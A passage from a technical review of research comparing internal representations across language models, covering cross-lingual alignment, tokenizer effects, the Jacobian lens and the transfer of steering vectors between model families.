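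Fitting a map on output vectors takes far less compute than fitting one on activations. It requires only the two unembedding matrices and a single regression, whereas a training run for Bello and colleagues' map took about 200 minutes on one node of a computing cluster, in addition to running both models on the text. An activation map fitted on a few hundred examples, like Huang and colleagues' map, can also take little compute, but it covers few directions and works best for concepts that resemble those examples.

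Using a single map for all layers is convenient, but it assumes that one matrix relates the two residual streams at every depth. This is plausible for a model and its pruned descendant, but two independently trained models may need a different matrix at each layer. Activation maps don't depend on this assumption, but the experimenter has to choose the layers, and a vector applied at six layers needs six maps. The choice may not need to be exact. Starting from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model at layer 20 and Chen and colleagues at layer 33, and both report at least some success. They used different behaviours and measures, so their results don't show which layer is better.

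The two kinds of map are also inaccurate for different concepts. Unembedding vectors vary most along directions that distinguish one next token from another. A map fitted on them may therefore be inaccurate for a direction that affects the output only through later layers, such as one that influences how the model compares two options before it outputs the letter of its answer. A map fitted on activations may be inaccurate along any direction in which the activations for the chosen texts hardly vary. The second problem is easier to fix, because the experimenter can add texts in which the behaviour varies but can't add shared tokens.

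## Training experiments that vary the vocabulary or the data

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in tokenizer, training text, size and training recipe, so a similarity score for the pair doesn't show which of these differences affect it. Researchers can separate the factors by training their own models and holding some factors fixed. Conneau, Wu and colleagues did this early on in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2020). They trained BERT models on one language each, compared them with CKA, and then fitted a linear map between them. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas the experiments below mostly use models that predict the next token.

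### Adding a second language

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) varied the training data and kept the tokenizer fixed. They trained 40 models, each with 310 million parameters, 12 layers, untied embeddings and the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. They trained some models only on English and the bilingual ones on alternating blocks, equal in size, of English and one of eight other languages, such as German or Chinese. Training lasted at most 3,000 steps, or about 98 million tokens, which is very little for a language model.

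A bilingual model could differ from an English-only one just because it was trained on less English or for more steps. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran one set of comparisons in which both models got 1,500 steps of English, and another in which both got 3,000 steps in total. They ran each set twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with separate ones. Pairs of English-only models with different random seeds show how much two runs differ even without a second language.

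For each pair of models, they fitted a Procrustes rotation on 3,000 common English words and compared 1,000 other English concepts. They matched token embeddings with token embeddings, and activations with activations at the same layer. The main measure uses 50 contrasts, such as white and red. For each contrast, u is the unit vector that points from one word to the other, and the disagreement is

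D = average over concepts of |x_A·u_A − x_B·u_B|,

where x is a concept's vector. If "wedding dress" had a projection of 0.2 in one model and 0.9 in the other, for example, it would contribute 0.7. A second measure compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 (the same neighbours) to 1 (none in common). The table covers the comparisons with shared documents, with the two training lengths averaged:

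| Measure | | Token embeddings | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasts | Two English-only models | 0.13 | 2.73 |
| | Extra disagreement with a second language | 0.014 | 0.386 |
| Neighbours | Two English-only models | 0.613 | 0.772 |
| | Extra disagreement with a second language | 0.029 | 0.015 |

The random seed appears to account for most of the disagreement between models in both token embeddings and activations, and the second language adds a little. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude instead that the second language changes activations more than embeddings, which their numbers support less well. On the contrast measure, the disagreement added by the second language is about 28 times larger in the activations, but the disagreement between two English-only models is also about 21 times larger there. The second language therefore increases disagreement by 14% in the activations and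 11% in the embeddings. The neighbour measure shows a larger effect in the embeddings, but Mukherjee and colleagues rely on the contrasts because the neighbour result depends on how many neighbours one counts.

The fitted rotation has no influence on these results. It turns a model's concept vectors and contrast vectors together, which leaves their dot products unchanged:

(xQ)·(uQ) = x·u.

Mukherjee and colleagues obtained 0.386 for the activations whether they fitted the rotation on embeddings or on activations. They present this as a sign that the result is robust, but any rotation would have given the same value. The experiment therefore compares the geometry of the two models and doesn't test whether a fitted map works on unseen words.

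The extra disagreement is small at the input, largest in the middle layers and smaller again towards the end. The peak remains when all vectors have the same length. This is compatible with the finding that released models resemble one another most in a middle phase, because the curve shows only what the second language adds to the difference between seeds. Middle layers could be the most similar overall and still be the ones a second language changes most. The estimates are rough, since each bilingual condition has one seed and the baseline comes from three pairs of English-only runs. A control set of 100 words for physical things, such as body parts, differed at least as much as the main set, so the effect isn't specific to cultural concepts.

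### Separate languages and separate tokenizers

Models can have similar geometry even if they share neither a tokenizer nor any training text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared Goldfish models in nine languages, each trained on a single language with its own tokenizer. Each model had 125 million parameters and about 1,000 megabytes of training text. Each pair of models processed translations of the same sentences. Zhou and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence, with more weight on later tokens, so they didn't have to match tokens across languages.

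At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the sentences of one language were shuffled. The gap hardly changed with depth. For individual words matched by a word aligner, the scores were 0.38 and 0.03, so whole sentences correspond much better than the words in them. Similarity rose with the amount of training text and was higher for languages with similar syntax. Leaked English cannot explain the similarity, because at most 0.1% of the text in the eight other corpora was English. Five models of about a billion parameters, from different research groups and in five languages, gave similar scores (0.71 for translated sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones).

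These comparisons change language and tokenizer together, so they don't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Zhou and colleagues also compared two English models with different tokenizers, Goldfish and Pythia-160M, and two Chinese ones. In both pairs, CKA was high at the embeddings and the last layer and lower in between. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models process text differently in the middle layers. But the models also differed in training data and recipe, and a few outlier coordinates in one model could cause the same drop in CKA.

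To fit maps, they used about 4,000 sentence pairs and tested on about 1,000 more. A map succeeds on a sentence if the mapped vector has a higher cosine with the translation than with any other candidate. In the harder version of the test, the candidates include the sentences used for fitting. The table gives averages at the last layer:

| Map | Test sentences only | All sentences | Mean squared error |
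|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

The rotation finds more translations than the affine map even though its error is higher. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that this is because retrieval by cosine depends only on direction. A rotation preserves all angles between the source vectors, whereas an affine map can reduce its error by stretching some directions and shrinking others.

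A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each sentence has a vector of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 and is always the same in both models. The second is 1, 0 or −1. Zero stays zero in the other model, but 1 and −1 switch sign 30% of the time. The best rotation leaves every vector as it is. Least squares multiplies the second number by 0.4, its average value in the other model when the source has 1. For sentences whose second number isn't zero, this lowers the mean squared error from 1.2 to 0.84.

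For a sentence with the source vector (1, 1), the rotation predicts (1, 1), which is correct in 70% of cases. The affine map predicts (1, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.93 with (1, 0) and 0.92 with (1, 1), so it always retrieves the wrong sentence. Least squares shrinks its predictions along directions that it can't predict well, which removes what distinguishes one sentence from another.

Retrieval also varied with depth, peaking at layers 6 to 8 of 12 on the harder test. For English sentences, it found the correct translation 98.1% of the time in French, 97.7% in Chinese and 92.2% in Arabic at layer 8, and 98.7% in Russian at layer 6. At the last layer, the average over all pairs was 77.5%. The lower accuracy there fits the expectation that the last layer depends more on each model's own vocabulary, but it could equally be an effect of language, since the next word often differs between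 a text and its translation.

Despite high retrieval, the rotation reproduces the activations poorly. For the same four language pairs at layer 8, the remaining error was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. About 70% of the squared error lay outside the target's 50 main directions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this part of the error may do no harm if the model doesn't use the directions it lies in, but directions with little variance can still affect the output.

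They tested this by moving facts between models. For example, the English model is given "The capital of Japan is", and the German model is given the same sentence about France in German. At the last token of the country's name, the rotated English activations replace the German ones from a chosen layer through the last. A trial succeeds if this makes the German word for Tokyo more likely. Across five target languages, 66% to 85% of trials succeeded, compared with 76% to 98% for activations from the target model itself and about 50% for random vectors. English activations without the rotation did worse than random vectors.

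Zhou and colleagues describe a success as flipping the prediction, but their measure is weaker, because the probability of Tokyo can rise while the German model still assigns a higher probability to Paris. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to give good results. With the starting layer fixed at 2, the success rate from English to German was 79.7% on capitals. For the continents of countries, the rate was 53.3%, compared with 5.3% for random vectors and 87.9% for the German model's own activations.

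Even so, the result fills part of the gap left by the stitching experiments, which used pairs that share a tokenizer. It is also much stronger than Cárdenas Piepereit's seven successes. The rotation came from averaged sentences, but the German model could use it at a single word in a different kind of text. Each trial replaced activations at many layers, so the experiment doesn't show which depth was necessary. Each trial also changed only one word's activations, a much smaller change than stitching makes.

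### Anchors shared during training

The Goldfish models share no weights, so their activations match only after a rotation. If one model learns two languages, both can end up in the same coordinates without a fitted map. *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) studies when this happens, using made-up languages for the board game Othello. Each language has its own tokens for the 64 squares, and a game is a sequence of moves. A move is one token in an "atomic" language, one to three tokens in a "split" language, and separate tokens for the row and column in a "compositional" language.

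They trained a transformer with eight layers on games in two languages, with each game in only one of them. They then trained a probe, here a small neural network, to read the state of the board from layer 6 during games in one language, and applied it unchanged to games in the other. In some models, the two languages used the same token for a few moves. Hua and colleagues call these anchor tokens. The table shows the share of squares that the transferred probe read correctly:

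| Anchor tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two atomic languages | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Four anchors give near-perfect alignment for all three pairs, judged against the accuracy of about 0.965 that a probe reaches on its own language. The pairs in the last two rows, which resemble two tokenizers that split the same text differently, need more anchors than two atomic languages do. Anchors can also work indirectly. A probe transferred with an accuracy of 0.97 between two languages that shared no tokens with each other but each shared four with a third.

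An anchor in mOthello is one row of a single embedding table. It is trained on games in both languages and influences what the model learns. In procedure A, by contrast, an anchor is a pair of rows from finished models. Neither row affected the other during training, so the pair only helps to find a map that already exists.

The number four therefore doesn't show how many shared tokens a fitted map needs. The activations in mOthello have 512 dimensions, and four pairs of vectors determine a linear map on at most four directions. The low scores without anchors also don't show that the two languages have different geometry, because a probe transferred without a map would fail even if the activations differed only by a rotation. Retrieval between the Goldfish models also failed without a map.

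Four tokens would also have much less influence in a real vocabulary. Games in the experiment last about 60 moves and cover nearly the whole board, so the anchors occur in almost every game.

Aligning two languages within a model did not guarantee that training on one would improve performance in the other. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned models on one language and measured how well they predicted legal moves in the other. With eight anchors, the languages were well aligned, but performance in the second language did not improve. It did improve when the model had learned to predict moves in a shared set of output tokens, whichever language the input was in. For two atomic languages, this setup also kept the transferred probe's accuracy at about 90%. A shared output vocabulary may therefore matter more than shared input tokens for making a change in one language affect predictions in another.

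### Changing the tokenizer

The choice of tokenizer can determine whether a model learns a common representation of numbers. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), linear probes on the stored vectors of number tokens, such as "347", read the last digit almost perfectly in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which have different tokenizers. The same study trained models to add six-digit numbers with two tokenizers. The model learned the same regularities, such as a number's last digit and whether it is even, when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but learned none of them when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. This is probably because there are 900,000 six-digit numbers, so each token occurs rarely. However, the vocabulary is extreme and the task is narrow.

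*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on which layers the tokenizer affects. It compares bilingual models whose tokenizers all have 64,000 tokens but serve 2, 5, 20 or 419 languages, so tokenizers that serve more languages have fewer tokens for each. The study measures how reliably a sentence's activation is closer to that of its translation than to those of other sentences. For English and German, this score first reaches 0.90 at layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer, and at layers 11, 12 and 13 with the others. The choice of tokenizer matters mostly in layers 0 to 8. Layers 9 to 15 are well aligned whichever tokenizer is used, apart from a drop at the last layer.

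This suggests that the model compensates for a poor split by assembling words from their pieces in its early layers, and that it needs more layers to do this when the pieces are smaller. However, both languages share the same weights, so the result shows how a tokenizer affects alignment within one model, and two separately trained models may behave differently.

*TokSuite* provides fourteen models that could be used to answer the question. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, and all share the same architecture, mixture of training data and number of training steps. Only the tokenizer differs, with vocabularies ranging from 259 tokens for the byte-level ByT5 to about 256,000. No published work appears to compare the activations of these models layer by layer. The original study tests their robustness to misspellings and unusual formatting, and a later one, *No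 Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), reports their benchmark scores. On an English analogy test, twelve of the fourteen score between 0.75 and 0.82, but models with similar scores can have different activations.

Measuring the similarity of these models layer by layer, at positions where both tokenizers have reached the same character, would show at which depths the tokenizer matters. Pairs with different tokenizers might be dissimilar in the early layers, become as similar as a pair with the same tokenizer by the middle layers, and diverge again near the output. In that case, the tokenizer would matter mainly near the input and output. If these pairs instead remained less similar at every depth, the difference in tokenizers would also limit transfer between middle layers. Stitching the models together could test whether a low rate of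 matching tokens causes poor generated text, which the correlation in Gorbett and Jana's released models cannot establish.

The measurement would need several controls, including one for the amount of text. All fourteen models trained on about 100 billion tokens, but that was about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for the Gemma 2 tokenizer, so part of any difference could come from the amount of text. *TokSuite* includes four models trained on equal amounts of text, which would help separate this effect from the tokenizer's.

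The shared starting point is a bigger problem, because it covers the layers as well as the vectors of shared tokens. Usama and Chang found that even untrained models can score higher on CKA than trained ones, and untrained models with identical layers should be especially similar. The effects of the shared start may also persist through training, since Zhang and Goldstein found that models with the same seed keep matching axes even when they learn from different data. High similarity between two *TokSuite* models would show that different tokenizers had not made them diverge. Testing whether models with different tokenizers converge from different starting points would require retraining at least some of the *TokSuite* models from other random seeds.

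## Static and layer-dependent vectors compared in the same models

The experiments described so far measured stored vectors and activations in different models, on different words and with different metrics, so their results are hard to compare. Murphy and Brostow compared both in the same 23 base models, using the same English words throughout. The models come from five families with different tokenizers. They added a third kind of vector, which shows how a change at a given layer affects the model's score for a given word. Their preprint also covers image and video models, but only the language models are relevant here.

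### From an unembedding row to a vector for each layer

An unembedding row uses the same coordinates as the last hidden state. Comparing it directly with activations from a middle layer assumes that all layers share those coordinates. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that this assumption works near the output but often fails at earlier layers. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoids the assumption by calculating how changes at the earlier layer affect the output.

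A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final state changes when the j-th number of an earlier activation changes slightly. Murphy and Brostow compute the lens for layer ℓ as follows:

1. Run the model on 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each (128 passages for the two largest models).
2. For each position p, calculate the Jacobian of the final state at p, and at every later position p′, with respect to the activation at layer ℓ and position p.
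3. Add these Jacobians up over p′, because a change at one position can affect all later ones.
4. Average the sums over positions and passages:

J = average of Σ ∂h_final(p′) / ∂h_ℓ(p), with the sum over p′ ≥ p.

5. Multiply the transpose of J by token t's unembedding row u, after merging the gain of the final normalization into that row:

v = Jᵀu.

The result, v, is token t's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. Ignoring the rescaling in the final normalization, adding a small vector δ at that layer changes the token's score, summed over the current and later positions, by about v·δ. For a given length of δ, the score therefore rises most when δ points in the direction of v. The method requires no training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) contrasts it in this respect with the tuned lens, an older method that fits a correction for each layer.

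Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has two numbers and that the layers after ℓ add three times the first number to the second, so (x, y) becomes (x, y + 3x). The unembedding row for "boat" is (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) at layer ℓ raises the score for "boat" by 3, because the later layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 3). The J-lens vector for "boat" is (3, 1), and its dot product with (1, 0) gives this increase of 3. The dot product of the unembedding row with (1, 0) is zero, which wrongly suggests that the addition has no effect.

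No layers follow the last hidden state, so J is the identity matrix there and the J-lens vector equals the unembedding row. The lens would also give the unembedding row at any earlier layer if all later layers left the hidden state unchanged, so the row is a natural static baseline for the layer-dependent vectors.

### How similar the vectors are across families

The models range from 160 million to 32 billion parameters and belong to the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Murphy and Brostow sampled 1,456 of the 13,369 words that are single tokens in all five tokenizers, spreading the sample evenly over the range of word frequencies. About two thirds of the sampled words are nouns.

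For each model and kind of vector, they subtracted the mean vector and computed the cosine between every pair of words. They then used debiased CKA to compare these tables of cosines for all 207 pairs of models from different families. For activations, they used each word's average over many snippets, as described earlier.

| Vectors | Depth | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding rows | None | 0.64 |
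| J-lens vectors | First layer | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors | 87% | 0.78 |
| Activations | Late layers | 0.76 |
| Activations with extreme values clipped | Late layers | 0.88 |

Shuffling the words of one model lowers the score for J-lens vectors to 0.002, so chance explains almost none of this agreement.

The score of 0.64 is high for matrices that different organizations trained with different vocabularies. J-lens vectors from late layers score higher, about the same as unclipped activations. But the comparison depends on how one treats outlier coordinates. Murphy and Brostow checked 17 models and, by their criterion, found such coordinates in the late activations of seven but in the J-lens vectors of only two, both from Gemma 3. Clipping raises the score for activations by 0.12, so the outliers had been lowering the measured similarity. After clipping, activations are the most similar of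 the three kinds of vectors.

The score for J-lens vectors starts below the score for the static rows, rises, and stays at about 0.78 between 60% and 87% of the depth. It must then fall, because the J-lens vectors at the last hidden state are the unembedding rows, which score 0.64. The vectors that produce the next token therefore match less closely across model families than the directions that lead to a word from somewhat earlier layers.

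A result in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. The paper decomposes the averaged Jacobian into input directions, each paired with an output direction and a strength σ. A word's J-lens vector is then a sum of the input directions, each weighted by σ times the overlap between the word's unembedding row and the corresponding output direction. Parts of the row that earlier layers hardly influence therefore almost disappear from the J-lens vector. Nobody has tested whether the models' unembedding rows differ mostly in those parts, but if they do, the J-lens vectors will be more alike than the rows.

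The low score at the first layer could mean that the models process words differently at the start, or that the lens describes early layers badly. Yan and colleagues found that the lens's error in Qwen3-8B shrinks towards the output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens's readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth. The plateau at 0.78 lies within that range, but the first layer is well outside it. Too little text probably didn't cause the low score, because lenses computed from two halves of the data agree almost perfectly.

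Larger models are somewhat more similar. The late-layer score for J-lens vectors rises by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with most of the rise below one billion parameters. Gemma 3 scores lowest at every size, at 0.66 to 0.71. Agreement also rises with depth and size when the comparison uses each word's ten nearest neighbours instead of all cosines.

### What the learned layers add

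J-lens vectors are built from unembedding rows, so part of their agreement comes from the unembedding matrix. Murphy and Brostow used several controls to separate this part from the layers' contribution.

A control experiment in ten models replaced all layers with random ones but kept the trained input, output and final normalization parameters. The score in late layers fell from 0.78 to 0.57. It didn't fall to zero because the residual stream carries vectors past the random layers almost unchanged, so this control mainly measures the trained unembedding matrix. Training the layers adds the remaining 0.21. This result is more informative than that of Usama and Chang's experiment, where the activations of entirely untrained models were more alike than those of trained ones.

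Another control statistically removes the unembedding matrix's contribution. Murphy and Brostow predicted each model's cosines between J-lens vectors from its cosines between unembedding rows, then compared only the prediction errors across models. The errors still had a CKA of 0.40 in early layers and 0.54 in late ones, so the layers add agreement that the static rows do not account for.

Models might also agree only because the same words occur together in all their training data. To test this, Murphy and Brostow removed the part of the cosines that they could predict from word co-occurrence in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and from GloVe vectors. The late-layer score fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. This small drop rules out the simplest statistical explanation. But 100 million tokens are a tiny sample of the models' training data, and counts of neighbouring words miss longer patterns, so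 some of the remaining 0.72 may still reflect regularities in the shared text.

All these scores depend on angles, so they change if one model's space is stretched. Murphy and Brostow therefore also used a measure that no invertible linear map can change. On a large sample of text, they took the dot product of each word's J-lens vector with the activations, which shows how strongly the activations push towards that word. They then measured how these values vary together for each pair of words s and t:

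Cov(v_s·h, v_t·h) = v_sᵀ Σ v_t,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. J-lens vectors follow the same rule as probes under a change of basis, so the dot products stay the same.

Late layers scored 0.91 on this measure, the highest value in the study. Keeping the activations but replacing the J-lens vectors with unembedding rows lowered the score to 0.58, and using Jacobians from random layers lowered it to 0.54. Similar wording cannot explain the agreement, because the two models in each pair were given different passages, and using the same passages gave the same score. This is the best evidence among the results without a fitted map that different model families share more than their unembedding matrices, because it doesn't depend on how either model scales its axes.

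### Transferring word vectors

Murphy and Brostow tested whether a map works on unseen words. They grouped 17 of the models by size, which gave 56 pairs, each with a source model and a receiving model from different families. They fitted each map on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that share no stem with them. They compared a Procrustes rotation with ridge regression.

To steer a model towards a word, they added the mapped vector at every position after the first 16 tokens of a prompt. They scaled the vector to the typical distance of an activation from the mean, which is a strong push. In late layers, a rotated J-lens vector made the word the model's top prediction in 97% to over 99% of cases, depending on the size of the models. The receiving model's own J-lens vector did so in 95%. At 53% of the depth, the rates were 95.5% for the rotated vector, 91.7% for the vector mapped by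 ridge regression and 98.2% for the model's own vector.

With every method so close to 100%, this measure cannot distinguish a good map from an excellent one. A stricter test looks at side effects. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and more so than "carburetor". For each steered word, Murphy and Brostow recorded the change in log-probability of 2,499 other words. They subtracted what all words gained on average from that push, and what each word gained on average from all pushes. They then computed the rank correlation between the side effects of the mapped vector and those of the receiving model's own vector:

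| Vectors | Map | 20–33% depth | 53% depth | 87% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | Rotation | – | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| J-lens vectors | Rotation with rescaled axes | – | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| J-lens vectors | Ridge | 0.85–0.86 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Unembedding rows | Ridge | 0.44–0.48 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The early-layer values come from a separate test with 20 pairs among five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. That test fitted each map on all words but one, so small differences from the other columns mean little. Maps fitted on shuffled word pairs scored no better than zero. For activations, the rotation scored 0.81 and ridge regression 0.89, both higher than for J-lens vectors.

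A rotation of J-lens vectors reaches 92% of the score of ridge regression at both depths. The second row of the table shows where most of the remaining 8% comes from. To obtain it, Murphy and Brostow rescaled the source's vectors until they varied equally in all directions, rotated them, and then gave them the receiving model's pattern of variation. In matrix form, the map is

C_B^½ R C_A^−½,

where C_A and C_B are the smoothed covariance matrices of the two models' J-lens vectors and R is the rotation. Apart from R, nothing in this map depends on how the two models correspond. It almost matches ridge regression, so what a rotation misses is mostly a difference in scale along each model's own axes.

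This test avoids the circularity in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, because the fit excluded the held-out words and any others with the same stem. It measures whether the receiving model responds to a mapped vector as it would to its own, not whether the two models respond alike. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own J-lens vectors, the side effects in models from different families correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for activation vectors. A transferred vector will therefore mostly have the receiving model's usual side effects, which can differ from those seen in the source model.

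In a smaller experiment that went beyond single words, Murphy and Brostow transferred persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, between four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-14B). Each vector is a difference between mean activations over whole replies. They fitted the rotations used for the transfer on the activations of 6,000 isolated words, leaving out the trait words. Across 12 pairs, the transferred vectors moved every trait that could be tested in the right direction, with on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector (95% interval 38% to 78%). The fitting data contained no examples of the behaviours, so this is better evidence for transfer across tokenizers than most of the steering experiments described earlier. The 57% average is also a more realistic estimate of how much of the effect survives transfer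 than the near-perfect matches in some of those experiments.

### Why the static map does worst in early layers

The map between unembedding rows doesn't depend on depth, so it gives the same vector for "boat", with the same error, whether the experimenter adds the vector at layer 5 or layer 30. The remaining layers process that error differently depending on where the vector is added.

Let u be the receiving model's own unembedding row for a word, and let u + e be the mapped vector, where e is the mapping error. Adding u or u + e at layer ℓ changes the final state by about Ju or J(u + e), respectively, where J is the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the state at layer ℓ. Near the output, J is close to the identity, so a small error has a small effect. In an early layer, J can shrink u and enlarge e.

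The earlier example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the map places "boat" at (−0.3, 1) instead of (0, 1), so its cosine with the correct vector is 0.96. If they are added just before the output, both vectors raise the score of "boat" by 1. If they are added at layer ℓ, the later layers leave the correct vector at (0, 1) but turn the mapped one into (−0.3, 0.1), which raises the score by only 0.1.

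The same error matters little for a J-lens vector. With (2.7, 1) in place of (3, 1), the final state changes by (2.7, 9.1) instead of (3, 10), which preserves 91% of the effect on "boat". J-lens vectors lie mainly along directions that the later layers amplify, so the intended effect is large compared with the error. Unembedding rows are not aligned in this way with the directions that matter in an early layer.

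This explains how the score can fall from 0.68 to below 0.5, but Murphy and Brostow did not measure how much the error grows from layer to layer. Yan and colleagues provide indirect support, since they found that changes in early layers affect the final states more than changes in late ones.

The benchmarks also differ. A mapped unembedding row is scored against the receiving model's own unembedding row, and a mapped J-lens vector is scored against that model's own J-lens vector. The drop in the static map's score in early layers therefore means that the map reproduces its own target less faithfully there. The score does not measure how well that target would steer the model. It also does not directly test EMB2EMB, which applies a static map to steering vectors from middle layers instead of to unembedding rows.

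For J-lens vectors, ridge regression works as well at 20% to 33% of the depth as in the middle, even though CKA is lower in early layers. This is possible because CKA treats stretching as a difference, while ridge regression can correct for it. Murphy and Brostow report only ridge regression at these depths, so it is unclear whether a rotation would also be good enough there.

### What the averages and the word list leave out

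The lens averages over contexts, so its result can differ from the effect in every individual context. If a direction raises the score of "boat" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens does not detect it. Ostrow and colleagues calculated 768 Jacobians, from the middle layer to the last, for each of four open models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B. The strengths and directions of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

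Murphy and Brostow reply that, for small changes, the averaged vector is still exactly the direction that raises a word's score most on average. Both claims are correct, and how much they matter in practice is an empirical question. In 19 models, the side effects predicted from each model's own J-lens vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured ones. The approximation is clearly useful but far from exact, partly because the experiments used large changes. It also favours effects that are the same in every context. Two models could agree well on these and still differ in how they use context, so the score of 0.78 doesn't describe their whole computation.

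The result may also depend on the averaging method. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect, and that the lens identified intermediate concepts better when they kept only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions. Nobody has yet used this version of the lens to compare models.

The word list favours agreement because it leaves out the digits, word fragments and other languages on which tokenizers differ most. Two of the five tokenizers, those of OLMo 2 and Llama 3, also have a common origin. Murphy and Brostow don't relate their scores to the overlap between vocabularies, so the experiment shows that common words can align despite different tokenizers, but not how much the difference reduces alignment. Except for the persona vectors, all the language-model results described here come from base models.

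The study does not test input embeddings separately. The score of 0.64 applies to the input rows only in the tied models, and only if the normalization gains are ignored. In the untied models, activations after the first layer come closest to the input vectors, but that layer has already changed them. A direct test would be simple, because the same 1,456 words have rows in every input matrix and CKA could be computed on those rows.
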